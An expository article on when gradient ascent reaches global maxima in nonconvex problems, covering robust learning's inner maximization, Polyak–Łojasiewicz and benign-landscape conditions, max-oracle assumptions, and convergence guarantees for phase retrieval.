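# When gradient ascent finds global maxima in nonconvex learning problems, and what convergence rates robust learning assumes for inner maximization

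## The inner maximization problem and what it means to solve it

Robust learning trains a model to do well in the worst case within a specified range of conditions, where ordinary training aims at the average case. The textbook example is an image classifier. Let $x$ be the classifier's adjustable parameters, let $y$ be a small change to the pixels of a training image (with a cap on how far any pixel may move), and let $f(x, y)$ be the loss, a number that is large when the classifier mislabels the altered image. Robust training looks for

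$$\min_x \max_y f(x, y).$$

The inner maximization searches for the pixel change $y$ that maximizes the loss $f(x, y)$ of a fixed classifier $x$. The maximum, $\Phi(x) = \max_y f(x, y)$, is called the value function. It is the classifier's worst-case loss, which the outer minimization tries to reduce. The same formula covers distributionally robust optimization (DRO), where $y$ is a probability distribution close to the one that produced the data.

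The order of minimization and maximization matters. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) describes adversarial training as a sequential game in which one player picks a classifier and the other sees it before picking the noise. For $f(x, y) = \sin(x + y)$, the player who picks second can set the sum to any value, so the min-max value is 1 and the max-min value is −1. Because the adversary responds to a known classifier, the inner problem changes whenever the classifier does.

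That inner problem is usually hard. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the maximization over perturbations is nonconcave for most modern model classes. It would be manageable if $f$ were concave in $y$, meaning that its graph never dips below a straight line drawn between two of its points. Jin and colleagues point out that the global min-max problem is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every instance. In practice, people run some number of gradient steps and treat the result as the maximum. Any candidate $\hat y$ satisfies $f(x, \hat y) \le \Phi(x)$, so this can only underestimate the maximum, and a failed search makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

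### Ascent on f is descent on −f

Gradient ascent repeats the update

$$y_{k+1} = y_k + \eta \nabla f(y_k),$$

where $\nabla f$ is the gradient in $y$ (the direction of steepest increase, with the slope as its length), $\eta$ is the step size, and $x$ stays fixed and drops out of the notation. When $y$ has to stay in an allowed set, each step ends by moving back to the nearest allowed point. This is projected gradient ascent, which the literature calls PGD (for "descent") even when it maximizes.

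Most optimization theory concerns minimization. Gradient ascent on $f$ visits the same points as gradient descent on $-f$, because $y + \eta \nabla f(y)$ equals $y - \eta \nabla(-f)(y)$. Negating a function turns convexity into concavity and local minima into local maxima, so a theorem about reaching the global minimum of $g$ also applies to reaching the global maximum of $-g$.

The sign has to flip on the function too. Consider $f(y) = (y + 0.2)^2$ with $y$ between −1 and 1. One descent step with $\eta = 1/2$ reaches the minimum from any starting point. Ascent from the right of −0.2 climbs to $y = 1$, where $f = 1.44$, but ascent from the left climbs to $y = -1$, where $f = 0.64$, and stays there. So a proof that gradient descent drives a network's training loss to zero is not, by itself, evidence that gradient ascent can drive the same loss to its maximum. The variables also differ, since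 training optimizes the network's weights and the inner maximization optimizes its inputs.

### Four outcomes that can pass for a solution

The same parabola separates four outcomes that papers and practitioners often run together.

At a stationary point the gradient is zero, or, on the edge of the allowed set, the projection cancels the step. Ascent started at exactly $y = -0.2$ never moves, although it is sitting on the global minimum. Stationarity is also the most that smoothness alone can deliver. A function is $\ell$-smooth if $\|\nabla f(y) - \nabla f(y')\| \le \ell \|y - y'\|$ for all pairs of points, and for such a function

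$$f(y') \ge f(y) + \langle \nabla f(y), y' - y \rangle - \tfrac{\ell}{2}\|y' - y\|^2 .$$

Substituting one unconstrained ascent step with $\eta = 1/\ell$ gives a guaranteed gain:

$$f(y_{k+1}) \ge f(y_k) + \tfrac{1}{2\ell}\|\nabla f(y_k)\|^2 .$$

The total gain cannot exceed $f^* - f(y_0)$, where $f^*$ is the global maximum, so at least one of the first $K$ iterates has a squared gradient norm of at most $2\ell\,(f^* - f(y_0))/K$. This bound shrinks to zero as $K$ grows, but it does not determine how close $f$ is to $f^*$ at that iterate.

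A local maximum is a point where the function's value is at least as high as at all nearby points. The point $y = -1$ is a spurious local maximum because its value is lower than the global maximum.

A value $f(\hat y)$ is near-global if $f(\hat y) \ge f^* - \zeta$ for a small inner error $\zeta$. At $y = -1$ the inner error is 0.8. The definition does not require $\hat y$ to be close to a maximizer, which suits robust training. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, remark that practitioners usually want the robust classifier and have little interest in recovering the noise.

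A near-global value at a known rate adds a formula for how $\zeta$ shrinks with the number of steps $K$. Without this formula, a proof can guarantee eventual success but leave unknown how much computation each training step needs.

A loss curve cannot distinguish these outcomes, because it plateaus whether ascent settles at $y = -1$ or at $y = 1$. The inner error $\zeta$ can't be computed directly either, since it depends on the unknown $f^*$. Finding a better point elsewhere gives a lower bound on $\zeta$, but failing to find one does not give an upper bound.

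### Conditions that rule out bad endings

Strong concavity is the most demanding of the usual assumptions. It requires a constant $\mu > 0$ such that, for all $y$ and $y'$,

$$f(y') \le f(y) + \langle \nabla f(y), y' - y \rangle - \tfrac{\mu}{2}\|y' - y\|^2 .$$

The function then curves downward by at least $\mu$ in every direction and has exactly one maximizer.

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition drops the demand on curvature and keeps only a relation between slope and height:

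$$\|\nabla f(y)\|^2 \ge 2\mu\,\bigl(f^* - f(y)\bigr) \quad \text{for all } y .$$

The PŁ inequality requires the gradient to be large wherever the objective is far below its maximum. In a min-max problem, the inequality must hold for every fixed $x$ with the same constant $\mu$, as formulated in *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex–PŁ Minimax Optimization* (Pan and Li, 2026).

Strong concavity implies the PL condition with the same constant. The right-hand side of the strong concavity inequality is largest at $y' = y + \nabla f(y)/\mu$, where it equals $f(y) + \|\nabla f(y)\|^2/(2\mu)$. Setting $y'$ to the maximizer of $f$ therefore gives $f^* \le f(y) + \|\nabla f(y)\|^2/(2\mu)$, which is the PL condition. *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (Garrigos and Gower, 2023) proves the same fact for minimization by completing a square.

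The reverse implication is false. In *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016) give the example $y^2 + 3\sin^2 y$, which is not convex but still satisfies the minimization version with $\mu = 1/32$. Its negative is a nonconcave function on which gradient ascent always converges to the global maximum. This is because the formula forces the gap $f^* - f(y)$ to be zero wherever the gradient is zero, so every stationary point is a global maximum.

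A benign landscape is a weaker property again. Its usual definition, as in *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018), allows two kinds of stationary point, global optima and strict saddles. For maximization this reads

$$\nabla f(y) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; f(y) = f^* \ \text{ or } \ \lambda_{\max}\bigl(\nabla^2 f(y)\bigr) > 0 ,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives. A positive value means that some direction curves upward and offers a way out. The function $-(y^2 - 1)^2/4$ is a one-dimensional example. It has two equally high peaks at $y = \pm 1$ and a stationary point at 0 where the curvature is +1. Problems with a built-in symmetry often look like this, with several equivalent solutions and saddles between them.

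Putting these together gives a chain:

$$\text{strong concavity} \Rightarrow \text{PL} \Rightarrow \text{every stationary point is a global maximum} \Rightarrow \text{benign landscape}.$$

None of the arrows can be reversed. The two-peaked function is a counterexample to the reverse of the last arrow, since its stationary point at 0 is not a maximum. For the middle arrow, Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock (2026) give the counterexample $(u^2 v - u - 1)^2 + (u^2 - 1)^2$ in *Smooth, globally Polyak–Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares*. This function's only stationary points are its two global minimizers, $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 2)$, but it is not PL.

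A benign landscape does not necessarily make optimization fast. *Why Do Local Methods Solve Nonconvex Problems?* (2021) uses a quantified version of the condition, in which every point has a large gradient, a clear escape direction or an optimum nearby. It then gives a running time for methods such as stochastic gradient descent that is polynomial in the dimension and the accuracy, though this can still be slow. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Gradient Descent* (2018) notes that plain gradient descent from a random start performs poorly on some strict-saddle problems, even though it does well on the benign problems people actually study. Flat saddles are worse because they have no curvature to indicate an escape direction. *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) uses "partially benign" for landscapes that meet only one of the two requirements,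 such as having no spurious optima but some flat saddles.

### How much the PL condition asks for

The PL condition is stronger than it looks. Boumal and colleagues show that, in the maximization version, any infinitely differentiable function that satisfies it on all of $\mathbb{R}^n$ has the form $f^* - \|\varphi(y)\|^2$ for a well-behaved map $\varphi$. Its maximizers form a connected set, which is a single point if it is bounded. The condition therefore rules out an inner problem with two separate, equally damaging perturbations, at least when $y$ ranges over the whole space.

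The guarantee of reaching a global maximum depends on the inequality holding everywhere. Łojasiewicz proved in 1963 that every real-analytic function satisfies an inequality of this type near each of its critical points, possibly with a different exponent. Near a spurious local maximum, such a local inequality implies only fast convergence to a value below the global maximum.

The condition is also hard to check. In *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, a retrospective on their own paper, Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026) say they know of no simple test for it, and note that the sum of two PL functions need not be PL. In robust training, if each image in a batch gets its own perturbation, the sum splits into separate problems. If each of these satisfies the condition, so does the sum, with the smallest of their constants. If all the images share a single perturbation, the condition can fail for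 the sum even when it holds for each image.

The retrospective also acknowledges that the condition cannot hold globally over the weights in standard neural-network training, because those objectives have stationary points that are not optimal. For perturbed images, the relevant variables are the inputs, and here the retrospective mentions PLNets, which were designed to satisfy the PL condition. The need for a special architecture suggests that we should not assume ordinary networks satisfy it.

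Pixel changes must also stay within their cap, so a maximum can lie on the edge of the allowed set, where the gradient need not be zero. The 2016 paper gives a modified condition, proximal-PL, that covers projected steps. This condition keeps the convergence proof simple, but according to the retrospective, showing that a function satisfies it "may not be easy at all".

### The rate that the PL condition gives

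With the guaranteed gain per step already in hand, the convergence proof takes two lines. The PL condition replaces the squared gradient by $2\mu$ times the gap:

$$f(y_{k+1}) \ge f(y_k) + \tfrac{1}{2\ell}\|\nabla f(y_k)\|^2 \ge f(y_k) + \tfrac{\mu}{\ell}\bigl(f^* - f(y_k)\bigr).$$

Subtracting both ends from $f^*$, and writing $\kappa = \ell/\mu$ for the condition number, gives

$$f^* - f(y_{k+1}) \le \Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\Bigr)\bigl(f^* - f(y_k)\bigr).$$

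The gap shrinks by the same factor at every step, which is called a linear rate, and about $\kappa \log\bigl((f^* - f(y_0))/\zeta\bigr)$ steps bring the inner error down to $\zeta$. The argument doesn't use concavity, so gradient ascent can provably solve a nonconcave problem quickly in this sense. For the upside-down wavy bowl, $\ell = 8$ and so $\kappa = 256$, and the bound guarantees a thousandfold reduction in the gap within 1,765 steps.

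Other assumptions give slower rates. For a smooth concave function, the error falls like $1/K$. When the gradients are noisy or the function has kinks, the standard guarantee for concave problems is $1/\sqrt{K}$. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2026) states a $1/\sqrt{K}$ bound on the average inner error of a DRO method. The table sets the constant in each bound equal to the initial gap, so that only the rates differ.

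| Bound on the inner error after $K$ steps | Steps to cut it by 1,000 | Steps to cut it by 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, $(1 - 1/\kappa)^K$ with $\kappa = 100$ | 688 | 1,375 |
| $1/K$ | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| $1/\sqrt{K}$ | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 |

Under a linear rate, reducing the error by a second factor of 1,000 takes as many iterations as the first, but under a $1/\sqrt{K}$ rate it takes a million times as many. No training loop could run that many at every step.

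A linear rate can still be slow, however. The retrospective attributes to Francis Bach the objection that $\mu$ may be so small that the linear rate loses to a sublinear one for any realistic number of steps. With $\kappa = 100{,}000$, the first row of the table becomes roughly 691,000 and 1.38 million steps, worse than $1/K$ in both columns. A paper that assumes the PL condition without estimating $\mu$ has assumed convergence but left open how many steps it takes in practice. Strong concavity also allows a faster rate than the PL condition does. Pan and Li recall that accelerated methods, which carry momentum from step to step, need only about $\sqrt{\kappa}$ times the logarithm under strong convexity, while the factor $\kappa$ is the best possible under the PL condition alone, a tenfold difference at $\kappa = 100$.

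### The max-oracle

Many proofs about robust training avoid the inner problem by postulating a subroutine for it. A max-oracle with accuracy $\zeta$ takes any $x$ and returns a $\hat y$ such that

$$f(x, \hat y) \ge \max_y f(x, y) - \zeta .$$

Unlike the conditions above, the max-oracle assumption concerns what an algorithm achieves and does not restrict the shape of $f$. In one dimension, for example, trying every point on a fine grid would satisfy it even if $f$ had spurious maxima. If $f$ is smooth and satisfies the PL condition, gradient ascent is also a max-oracle, with the complexity just derived.

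Jin and colleagues analyse gradient descent on $x$ with a max-oracle for $y$, and bound the expected squared gradient of a smoothed version of $\Phi$. One term in the bound falls like $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ outer steps, but the other, $4\ell\zeta$, comes from the oracle's error and does not shrink with more outer steps.

Lin and colleagues calculate how many steps gradient ascent needs to implement the oracle. Up to constants, and with $D$ the diameter of the allowed set, it needs $\kappa \log(\ell D^2/\zeta)$ steps if $f$ is strongly concave in $y$ and $\ell D^2/\zeta$ steps if $f$ is merely concave. They call the method "inapplicable" in the nonconcave case because there is no efficient way to reach the global optimum. Yet their introduction lists the training of adversarially robust neural networks among typical problems that are concave in $y$. That is hard to accept as a description of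 pixel perturbations of a deep network, though it may be a useful idealization.

Slippage of this kind is common and sometimes visible. *Global Convergence and Variance-Reduced Optimization for a Class of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (Yang, Kiyavash and He, 2020) states that a two-sided PL condition, one inequality for $x$ and one for $y$, holds for robust least squares. The same sentence adds that the condition "potentially" holds for problems in adversarial learning and robust phase retrieval. The paper proves only the first claim, and later papers that cite the sentence can easily miss the difference.

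For any problem where gradient ascent is supposed to find the worst case, we need to determine which of these properties have been proved for that objective, which have only been measured in experiments, and which the convergence proof assumes.

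## Phase retrieval: global convergence from random starting points

Phase retrieval means reconstructing a signal from measurements that record its strength but lose its sign or phase. In X-ray crystallography, for instance, detectors register the intensity of the diffracted waves but cannot follow their phases. The unknown is a vector $x_\star$ of $d$ numbers. Each of $m$ measurements projects it onto a known vector $a_i$ and squares the result, which gives the reading $b_i = (a_i^\top x_\star)^2$. The usual approach looks for a candidate $x$ that reproduces the readings, by minimizing

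$$f(x) = \frac{1}{4m}\sum_{i=1}^m \bigl((a_i^\top x)^2 - b_i\bigr)^2 .$$

This quartic loss is not convex. Minimizing the same loss trains a single artificial neuron that squares its input, so phase retrieval is also a small test case for neural networks. In this section $x$ is the only variable, and there is no adversary yet. Since $x_\star$ and $-x_\star$ produce identical readings, "recovering the signal" means recovering it up to sign (or up to a phase, if the numbers are complex).

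Phase retrieval matters here because it is one of the few nonconvex problems in which plain gradient descent provably converges from a random starting point to a global optimum at a known rate. With exact measurements, the global minimum is also known to be 0, so the loss directly measures the remaining error, which it does not do in robust training.

### One unknown number

Take $d = 1$, a single measurement with $a_1 = 1$, and $x_\star = 1$. The loss becomes $f(x) = (x^2 - 1)^2/4$, the two-peaked function of the previous section turned upside down. Its derivative is $x^3 - x$, so gradient descent with step size 0.1 repeats

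$$x_{k+1} = x_k\,(1.1 - 0.1\,x_k^2).$$

Near 0, the second term is negligible, so $x$ grows by about 10% per step. Near 1, substituting $x_k = 1 - e$ gives a new error of $0.8e$ plus smaller terms, so the error shrinks by about 20% per step. A run from $x_0 = 0.01$ goes as follows.

| Step | $x$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.24995 |
| 24 | 0.098 | 0.245 |
| 48 | 0.714 | 0.060 |
| 60 | 0.965 | 0.0012 |
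| 108 | within $10^{-6}$ of 1 | below $10^{-12}$ |

The slow phase lasts roughly $\log 100/\log 1.1 \approx 48$ steps, the time it takes to grow by a factor of 100 at 10% per step. Halfway through, the loss has fallen by only 2%, so someone watching the loss curve could easily conclude that descent had finished. Starting a hundred times closer to 0 would add only 48 more steps.

At $x = 0$ the gradient vanishes although the loss is 1/4, so the PL condition fails. A short calculation shows how it fails:

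$$f'(x)^2 = x^2(x^2-1)^2 = 4x^2 f(x).$$

The condition requires $f'(x)^2 \ge 2\mu f(x)$, which holds at a given $x \neq \pm 1$ only if $\mu \le 2x^2$, so no positive $\mu$ works for every $x$. The landscape is still benign, as the previous section noted, because descent can escape from 0 in either direction.

The PL condition does hold between the starting point and the solution, with $\mu = 2 \times 0.01^2 = 0.0002$ and smoothness constant $\ell = 2$, so the condition number is 10,000. The PL bound then guarantees the accuracy of the table's last row after about 260,000 steps, even with the larger step size $1/\ell = 0.5$, whereas the actual run took 108. The bound is so loose because it uses the smallest value of $\mu$ for every step, while the local value, $2x^2$, rises by about 21% per step as $x$ moves away from 0.

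The failure at the origin occurs in every dimension. Squared projections are the same for $x$ and $-x$, so any loss built from them satisfies $f(x) = f(-x)$ and, if smooth, has zero gradient at 0. No smooth loss of this kind can therefore satisfy the PL condition globally unless the signal is zero, which is a problem for papers that cite phase retrieval as a possible PL example.

As with the parabola in the previous section, none of this applies to gradient ascent on the same function. Gradient ascent on $f$ from 0.01 converges to 0, where $f = 0.25$, although $f(2) = 2.25$. The results that follow are about maximizing $-f$.

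### The landscape in many dimensions

Sun, Qu and Wright (2016) begin *A Geometric Analysis of Phase Retrieval* with an experiment in which they fixed a complex signal of length 100 and about 2,300 random measurements, then ran gradient descent from 100 random starting points. Every run seemed to end at the signal, up to phase. This is surprising because one would expect a nonconvex quartic to have many bad minima.

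The explanation is easiest to see with infinitely many measurements. If the $a_i$ are standard Gaussian vectors (independent, normally distributed entries) and $\|x_\star\| = 1$, the real-valued loss averages out to

$$F(x) = \tfrac14\bigl(3\|x\|^4 + 3 - 2\|x\|^2 - 4(x^\top x_\star)^2\bigr).$$

This function has a local maximum at 0, with value 3/4, and global minima at $\pm x_\star$. Its other stationary points are saddles that form a sphere of radius $1/\sqrt3$ in the subspace perpendicular to $x_\star$. At each saddle, the loss is 2/3 and the curvature in the directions $\pm x_\star$ is −2, so a small step in either direction reduces the loss.

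With finitely many measurements, the loss only approximates its average, and random fluctuations could create spurious local minima. Sun and colleagues prove that, with high probability, they do not once $m$ exceeds a constant times $d\log^3 d$. At every point, the gradient is large, some direction has clearly negative curvature, or a solution is nearby. Near the solutions, the loss is strongly convex except along one flat direction, where only the phase changes. They also show that a trust-region method, which repeatedly minimizes a quadratic approximation of the loss within a small ball, finds a solution in polynomial time, though they concede that it "may not be the most practical algorithm".

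Chen, Chi and colleagues (2018) write in *Gradient Descent with Random Initialization* that general theory turns the landscape result into almost-sure convergence for plain gradient descent, but without a rate. Fougereux, Josz and Li (2024) point out in *Global convergence of gradient descent for phase retrieval* that even almost-sure convergence takes more work, because the general theorem assumes a finite smoothness constant over the whole space and the quartic objective has none. They fill this gap by showing that gradient trajectories stay bounded. Under a condition on the measurement vectors, gradient descent with small enough steps then reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point, but the result gives no bound on the number of steps.

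General-purpose theory gives an iteration count for a variant of gradient descent that adds random perturbations to escape saddle points. For phase retrieval, Chen and colleagues calculate this count as about $d^3 + d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for accuracy $\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For $d = 1000$, the first term alone is a billion. In their simulations with up to 1,000 unknowns and $m = 10d$, ordinary gradient descent reached five correct digits in about 200 iterations.

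### Why the number of steps grows only like log d

Their theorem closes this gap. With Gaussian measurements, a random start $x_0$ drawn from $\mathcal N(0, I/d)$ and a small constant step size, gradient descent comes within $\varepsilon$ of the signal in

$$O\bigl(\log d + \log(1/\varepsilon)\bigr)$$

iterations, with probability approaching one as $d$ grows. The two terms correspond to the two phases of the one-dimensional run.

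To see why, split the iterate into a part along the signal, of size $\alpha_t$, and a perpendicular part of size $\beta_t$. Under the averaged loss these two numbers evolve on their own:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \bigl\{1 + 3\eta\,[1 - (\alpha_t^2+\beta_t^2)]\bigr\}\,\alpha_t, \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \bigl\{1 + \eta\,[1 - 3(\alpha_t^2+\beta_t^2)]\bigr\}\,\beta_t .$$

A random vector in high dimension is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so $\alpha_0$ is only about $1/\sqrt d$ while $\beta_0$ is close to 1. In the first few steps $\beta$ falls toward $1/\sqrt3$, the radius of the saddles. At that radius $\alpha$ is multiplied by $1 + 2\eta$ at each step, so with $\eta = 0.1$ the signal part grows by 20% per step and the iterate moves away from the saddles. For $d = 1000$ the signal part has to grow about 32-fold, which takes 19 steps at that rate. For $d = 10^6$ it takes 38. Once $\alpha$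 is close to 1, the $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ phase begins, and the perpendicular part is multiplied by 0.8 at each step.

These recursions are exact only for infinitely many measurements. With finite $m$, each gradient has a random fluctuation, and early on the fluctuation's component along the signal must be much smaller than $1/\sqrt d$, or it will overwhelm the signal. If the current iterate were independent of the measurement vectors, the central limit theorem would give a fluctuation of about $1/\sqrt m$, up to logarithms, and slightly more than $d$ measurements would be enough. But the iterate depends on these vectors because every earlier step used them. Some earlier proofs for related methods avoid this problem by assuming fresh measurements at each of the early steps. A uniform bound over all $x$ would not solve it, because the fluctuation is far too large at some points.

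Leave-one-out analysis deals with this dependence. For each measurement $l$, the proof introduces an auxiliary run of gradient descent, used only in the analysis, that starts from the same point but never uses measurement $l$. Its iterates are therefore independent of $a_l$, so their projections onto $a_l$ are small, at most about $\sqrt{\log m}$, whereas a vector of the same length aligned with $a_l$ could reach $\sqrt d$. Deleting one measurement out of $m$ hardly changes the path, and the proof shows by induction that the original iterates stay close to the auxiliary ones. Their projections onto $a_l$ are therefore small too. To control the fluctuation of $\alpha$, the proof uses a second family of auxiliary runs, in which the components of the $a_i$ along the signal direction have randomly flipped signs.

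The argument also shows why the general-purpose count was so pessimistic. That count covers all of space, including points that the actual path never goes near. When $x$ lines up with one of the $a_i$, the curvature of the loss is about $d^2/m$, which is roughly $d$ when $m$ is close to $d$, so an analysis that allows for such points has to assume tiny steps.

The theorem requires $m \ge C d\log^{13} m$ for a sufficiently large constant $C$. Even with $C = 1$ and $d = 1000$, that is about $10^{26}$ measurements, whereas the simulations used 10,000. Chen and colleagues expect that sharper probability tools would lower the exponent. The random start must also have a signal component of at least $1/\sqrt{d\log d}$, and the probability of missing this threshold shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{\log d}$, which is still 0.27 at a million unknowns. *Convergence Analysis of Reshaped Wirtinger Flow with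 Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) proves the same iteration count for an algorithm that fits magnitudes instead of squares, with $m$ of order $d\log^2 d\,\log^3 m$. Again taking the constant as 1 and $d = 1000$, that is about 400 million measurements, which is far fewer but still far more than are needed in practice. Chen and colleagues' theorem convincingly explains the mechanism and the logarithmic growth for gradient descent, but the claim that ten measurements per unknown are enough rests on experiment.

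### How many measurements make the landscape benign

*Towards the optimal construction of a loss function without spurious local minima* notes that $2d - 1$ generic measurements determine a real signal and $4d - 4$ determine a complex one, so ideally the number required would be a constant times $d$. For the quartic loss, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2022) reduce Sun, Qu and Wright's requirement of order $d\log^3 d$ measurements to order $d\log d$ in *Nearly optimal bounds for the global geometric landscape of phase retrieval*. They divide the space into regions and find that order $d$ measurements suffice everywhere except close to the solutions, where their proof of strong convexity uses the extra factor of $\log d$.

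That logarithm comes from rare, large measurements. The matrix of second derivatives is

$$\nabla^2 f(x) = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \bigl(3(a_i^\top x)^2 - (a_i^\top x_\star)^2\bigr)\,a_i a_i^\top .$$

Among $m$ Gaussian measurements, the largest value of $(a_i^\top x_\star)^2$ is about $2\log m$. Moving $x$ about $\sqrt{\log m/d}$ from the solution is enough to make $a_i^\top x$ nearly zero for that measurement. Its term then contributes a curvature of about $-2d\log m/m$ in the direction of $a_i$, while the other terms together contribute a positive constant. If $m$ is much smaller than $d\log d$, the total curvature in that direction is negative.

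Liu, Wang and Wu (2023) prove this effect in *The Local Landscape of Phase Retrieval Under Limited Samples*. If $m$ is of smaller order than $d\log d$ and $d$ is large enough, the loss has negative curvature somewhere within a distance of about $\sqrt{\log m/d}$ of the solution. They also prove that if $m$ grows faster than $d$, the negative gradient points toward the solution throughout a ring around it, and descent started there converges exponentially fast to a point whose distance from the solution vanishes as $d$ grows. The argument fails only in the ball inside the ring, whose radius is $1/\sqrt d$ up to logarithmic factors. In their experiments with $m = 5d$, the nonconvexity appeared only for $d$ above 10,000.

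Nobody has proved that the tiny ball contains a bad minimum, and nonconvexity alone does not imply one. The case between $d$ and $d\log d$ is therefore open for the quartic loss, as McRae (2026) notes in *Phase retrieval and matrix sensing via benign and overparametrized nonconvex optimization*. The first version of the paper by Fougereux and colleagues claimed a better sample size, but the claim relied on a published inequality that turned out to be false. The claim would also have contradicted the results of Liu and colleagues, and the current version withdraws it.

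Physicists have studied the open case with simulations and non-rigorous calculations. *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks* (2020) describes a set of high-loss states that attract gradient descent. As the number of measurements per unknown increases, these states change from minima into saddles that slope toward the signal. The ratio conjectured to be sufficient is $m/d = 13.8$. Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026), in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, count the minima of a related loss that divides each squared error by roughly the size of its reading. Above a finite ratio $m/d$, their upper bound on the number of bad minima vanishes. In simulations with 512 unknowns, gradient descent starts to succeed well below that ratio, where the bound still allows exponentially many bad minima but typical ones have already become unstable in the direction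 of the signal. So gradient descent may not need a landscape free of bad minima, although the bound does not prove that bad minima exist at those lower ratios.

Changing the loss removes the logarithm from the required number of measurements. *Towards the optimal construction of a loss function without spurious local minima* (2018) adds a factor to the quartic loss that suppresses extreme terms, and proves that order $d$ measurements then rule out spurious minima. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *The global landscape of phase retrieval I*, get the same order with smoothed versions of a loss that compares magnitudes. In their experiments, random starts beat carefully constructed ones in success rate and speed. A companion paper, *The global landscape of phase retrieval II* (2021), gets the same order by dividing the quartic by a quadratic. The smoothed magnitude losses and the quotient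 losses grow only quadratically far from the origin, so one large measurement cannot dominate them, just as it cannot dominate the modified quartic. The logarithm therefore seems to come from the quartic loss rather than from phase retrieval itself.

These statements give only orders of magnitude, and constants matter when $m/d$ is 3 or 10. *Approximate Message Passing with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval* (2026), which studies a different iterative method with $m$ proportional to $d$, notes that earlier results on random starts generally do not identify the exact $m/d$ required.

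### Searching over a matrix

Another way to avoid the logarithm is to keep the quartic loss and enlarge the search space. This method replaces the vector $x$ with a $d \times p$ matrix $X$ and fits $\|X^\top a_i\|^2$ to the readings. The problem is the original one when $p = 1$ and is overparameterized when $p > 1$, since $X$ then has more entries than the signal.

For one unknown and $p = 2$, the loss becomes $(u^2 + v^2 - 1)^2/4$. The two separate solutions $\pm 1$ merge into a circle, and there are more descent directions. The origin is still a stationary point with loss 1/4, so the wider problem does not satisfy the PL condition either.

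McRae proves that with order $d$ measurements and $p$ of order $\log d$, the landscape is benign, meaning that every point with zero gradient and no downward curvature satisfies $XX^\top = x_\star x_\star^\top$ and so yields the signal. The result also covers many non-Gaussian random measurements. The key inequality in the proof bounds the misfit at such a point by $2/(p+2)$ times a measure of its distance from the truth, so a larger $p$ gives a tighter bound. Having $pd$ unknowns instead of $d$ does not require more data, because $XX^\top$ and the matrices $a_i a_i^\top$ are all positive semidefinite (they have no negative eigenvalues), which prevents the errors from the extra columns from cancelling one another in the measurements. In experiments with 50 unknowns and few measurements, $p = 3$ recovered the signal in all 100 trials, while smaller values of $p$ failed on some of the same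 problems.

This theorem gives no iteration count. The solution has rank one, so the extra columns of $X$ must shrink to zero, but near the solution the loss grows only like the fourth power of their size, which slows gradient descent. McRae thinks an existing modification of gradient descent could probably supply a rate but does not derive one. A sequel, *Phase retrieval via overparametrized nonconvex optimization* (McRae, 2026), shows that a constant $p is enough if the loss compares magnitudes instead of squares. That loss is not smooth, so the paper also offers a smooth reformulation with nearly identical guarantees.

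Coded diffraction patterns are a more realistic model than Gaussian measurements, which laboratories do not make. In this model, a mask modulates the signal before the optics take its Fourier transform. Each mask yields $d$ readings that depend on one another, so proofs that assume independent measurements do not apply. In *Stable Recovery and Benign Overparameterized Landscapes for Phase Retrieval* (September 2026), Cai, Jin and colleagues give what they believe is the first benign-landscape guarantee for this model. They use order $\log d$ random masks and a matrix with order $\log^5 d$ columns. Every local minimum gives the signal when the readings are exact, and they bound the distance between local minima and the signal when the readings are noisy.

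The width that the theorem requires is a weakness. With all constants set to 1, $\log^5(2d)$ is about 25,000 for $d = 1000$, so the matrix would have 25 times as many columns as rows. For an image with a million pixels, it is about 640,000, so the matrix would be 64% as wide as a full square matrix. The theorem shows that the landscape becomes benign at a width that is negligible compared with $d$ as $d$ grows, but at these sizes the computation is still large.

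### What the guarantees rest on

All these proofs require sufficiently many random measurements. With very few measurements, such as $d + 1$, phase retrieval is NP-hard. Recovering a discrete signal from only the magnitudes of its Fourier transform is also intractable in general, which is why the masks have to be random. The theorem on random starts also assumes that the signal is fixed before the measurement vectors are drawn.

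Inner maximization over pixel changes lacks the structure of phase retrieval. A network's trained weights and one particular image define the objective. These are not independent random draws, and the problem has no built-in solution whose value is known in advance. The two-phase mechanism might still operate there, but the phase-retrieval theorems don't justify assuming that it does.

When readings are noisy or corrupted, a global minimum of the loss can be far from the signal. Suppose that in the earlier one-dimensional problem, 99 of 100 readings equal 1 and one equals 1,000. The quartic loss then has its minima where $x^2$ equals the average reading, 10.99, or $x \approx \pm 3.3$. The landscape is as benign as before, and descent quickly finds one of these minima. Finding a global minimum would be enough for inner maximization, where only the value matters, but phase retrieval fails here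 because it has to recover the signal.

Using absolute errors instead of squared ones helps because the best fit in this example then depends on the median reading, which is still 1. Zheng and Xue (2024), in *Smoothed Robust Phase Retrieval*, replace such a loss with a smooth approximation. They prove that, with exact readings, the smoothed loss has no spurious minima and a local version of the PL condition gives gradient descent a linear rate near the solution. If a small share of the readings is arbitrarily wrong and the rest are exact, the landscape stays benign except in a small neighbourhood of the solutions, whose radius is proportional to the amount of smoothing and grows with the share of wrong readings. These results all assume that the vectors $a_i$ are random.

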